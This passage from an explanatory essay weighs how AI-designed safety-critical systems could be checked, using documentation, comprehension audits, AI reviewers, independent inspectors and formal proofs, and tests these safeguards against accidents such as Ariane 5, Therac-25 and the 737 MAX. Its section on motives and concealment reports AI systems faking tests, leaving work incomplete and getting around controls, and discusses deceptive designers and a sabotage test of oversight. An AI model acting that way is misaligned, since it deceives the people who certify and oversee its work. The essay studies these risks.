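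The best answer to Naur is that AI can write down its reasons much more fully than busy engineers do. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied a 21,000-line tool that Anthropic's Claude wrote over several weeks, with no human-written code. The project kept complete transcripts, a to-do list, a register of the rules of thumb in the code and a note of the tool's limitations. That note is close to the declaration of limitation that the Ariane inquiry wanted, and a newcomer could search the transcripts for the reason behind a choice.

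The explanations were sometimes wrong. Leith found Claude 94.3% accurate when it reported or checked a fact, 91.1% when it explained how existing code worked, 89.3% when it diagnosed a cause and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. About one response in four or five contained at least one factual error. The study covered a single project, and AI models did much of the checking. Still, a wrong explanation in a safety file might be worse than a missing one, because a certifier who believed it could stop asking questions.

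*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment relevant to Naur's worry. A new group of developers, working without AI, had to extend programs that earlier participants had written, some of them with an AI assistant. The paper reports that the AI-assisted programs were no harder to maintain. But a human developer had helped write each program, so the experiment did not cover designs that nobody had followed.

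Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to make sure that somebody understands AI-designed systems. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team understood a key part, development would stop until somebody did. Auditing only a sample keeps the cost down, and people who know they may be questioned have more reason to study what they approve. Staff would not have to explain a trained model's internals, because nobody in the industry understands those well enough, so the proposal would do more for AI-written programs and circuits than for opaque models.

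### Motives and concealment

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS out of the manual, because it had promised airlines that pilots would not need simulator training. An AI designer has no sales to protect, and might supply a complete list of automatic functions if its developer asked for one. But if its developer's instructions include "the new aircraft must not require simulator training", the AI has the same incentive as Boeing's staff. An instruction to keep the manual short could have a similar effect.

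An AI might also conceal something for reasons that nobody gave it. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that left work incomplete, faked tests or got around controls. None of the behaviours they list involved deliberately putting a hazard in a finished product, and in the hidden-objective experiments researchers planted the behaviour themselves. Concealment would still be the hardest case for disclosure rules, because a deceptive designer asked for more documents might only produce more false ones. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to instruct an AI to sabotage an experiment and see whether the company's normal oversight detects it.

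### More tests and more inspectors

AI can write tests as easily as it writes code. In Leith's project, Claude introduced a real error that its own tests later caught 14.3% of the times it generated code. Studies of accepted code don't include such errors, and nobody knows how many others the tests missed.

AI can also inspect work that people have already approved. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and concluded that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. Catching a third of the bugs that skilled engineers missed would be useful, but this is Anthropic's estimate of its own product.

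If an inspector finds a third of the hidden hazards in the hypothetical product with 5,000 features, the average number remaining falls from 1.0 to 0.67. Four inspectors who each independently catch a third would reduce it to (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2. Four copies of the same model would do worse because they would tend to miss the same hazards, just as Ariane 5's two navigation units shared one flaw. Models from different companies might be more independent. Improta and colleagues found that code from the three model families they studied had a similar style, distinct from human code. This does not prove that the models make the same mistakes, but it is a reason to check before multiplying their error rates.

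Separate products can also share a flaw if their designers rely on the same AI model. If 100 companies work independently and each has a 1% chance of building a particular flaw into its product, on average one product will have it. If they all rely on one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model always makes this mistake, there is a 99% chance that no product has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The average is the same, but in the bad case all 100 products fail in the same way, possibly including one that a customer bought as a backup for another. One advantage of a shared mistake is that once somebody finds it, every company knows what to look for.

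Extra tests also help less when the AI uses them to optimise its design, as the searches that produced Thompson's tone detector and Layzell's accidental radio did.

### Machine-checked proof

*Formal verification* avoids the limits of testing by covering every input. Engineers write a specification in mathematical language and prove that the program always meets it. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (Congdon, 2025) compares a test to an experiment, which can show that a program works only in the conditions tried. A proof would remove the need for the million years of testing in Butler and Finelli's hypothetical case, at least for errors in the program itself.

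Proving software correct has been too expensive in most cases. Kleppmann's example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. As of 2009, proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, Leith's 21,000-line tool would need about 48 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to write most proofs within a few years, with little or no human help. If the AI writes nonsense, it does no harm, because a small, separately verified program checks each step and makes the AI try again when a step is invalid.

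He concedes that the specification then becomes the difficult part, because someone still has to decide which properties matter and state them correctly. He hopes AI can help by translating between ordinary and formal language, and he considers the risk of losing meaning in the process manageable.

### Trying the safeguards on past accidents

For each safeguard, the table lists the accident it would have been most likely to prevent and one it would probably not have prevented. These are judgements, and they assume that somebody acts on the safeguard's results.

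| Safeguard | Best chance of preventing | Probably no help with |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that software obeys a stated safety rule | Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler and Yakima | Asiana 214, because the autothrottle did what its designers intended |
| A record of every assumption, checked whenever the design changes | Ariane 5 | Chernobyl, because the designers had recorded the rod effect and dismissed it |
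| Many more tests | Ariane 5, if they combined the real software with the new trajectory | The Comet, because repeating the test on the same strengthened cabin would have given the same false comfort |
| An AI that inspects the design | Three Mile Island, if it noticed that the valve light showed only a command | The 737 MAX, because an engineer had already asked about the single sensor |
| A designer with no wish to avoid pilot training | Lion Air 610, possibly | Ethiopian 302, because airlines already knew about MCAS |

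For the Therac-25, the rule would have been simply that the X-ray current must never flow unless the target and filter are in the beam's path. Any attempt to prove that the program obeyed it would have failed, because an operator's edit could change one setting without the other, and the counter sometimes skipped the position check. An attempted proof would also have caught the AOA DISAGREE fault on the 737 MAX, where Boeing wanted the alert on every aircraft but the software showed it only on those with the optional dial.

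MCAS is a harder case. The software would have passed a check against a specification that told it to lower the nose whenever its sensor read high, and to do so again after a pause. To catch the hazard, Boeing would have needed a different rule, such as that one faulty sensor must never cause the stabilizer to move so far that the pilots cannot recover. To prove that the software met this rule, engineers would have had to state how fast pilots react. If they had used Boeing's figure of four seconds and assumed that pilots fully reversed each movement, the proof might have succeeded, even though two aircraft with this software crashed.

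Engineers could have proved that the horizontal bias on Ariane 5 would never overflow as long as the rocket stayed within Ariane 4's range of speeds. The proof would have been correct, but the rocket would still have broken up because it flew outside that range. To use a proof checker, however, the engineers would have had to write the range down, and a reviewer could then have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

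A proof about a program also assumes that the computer runs it correctly. If Daniels is right that a flipped bit upset the A320's L104 software, engineers could have proved every line correct and still needed spare copies of the critical values.
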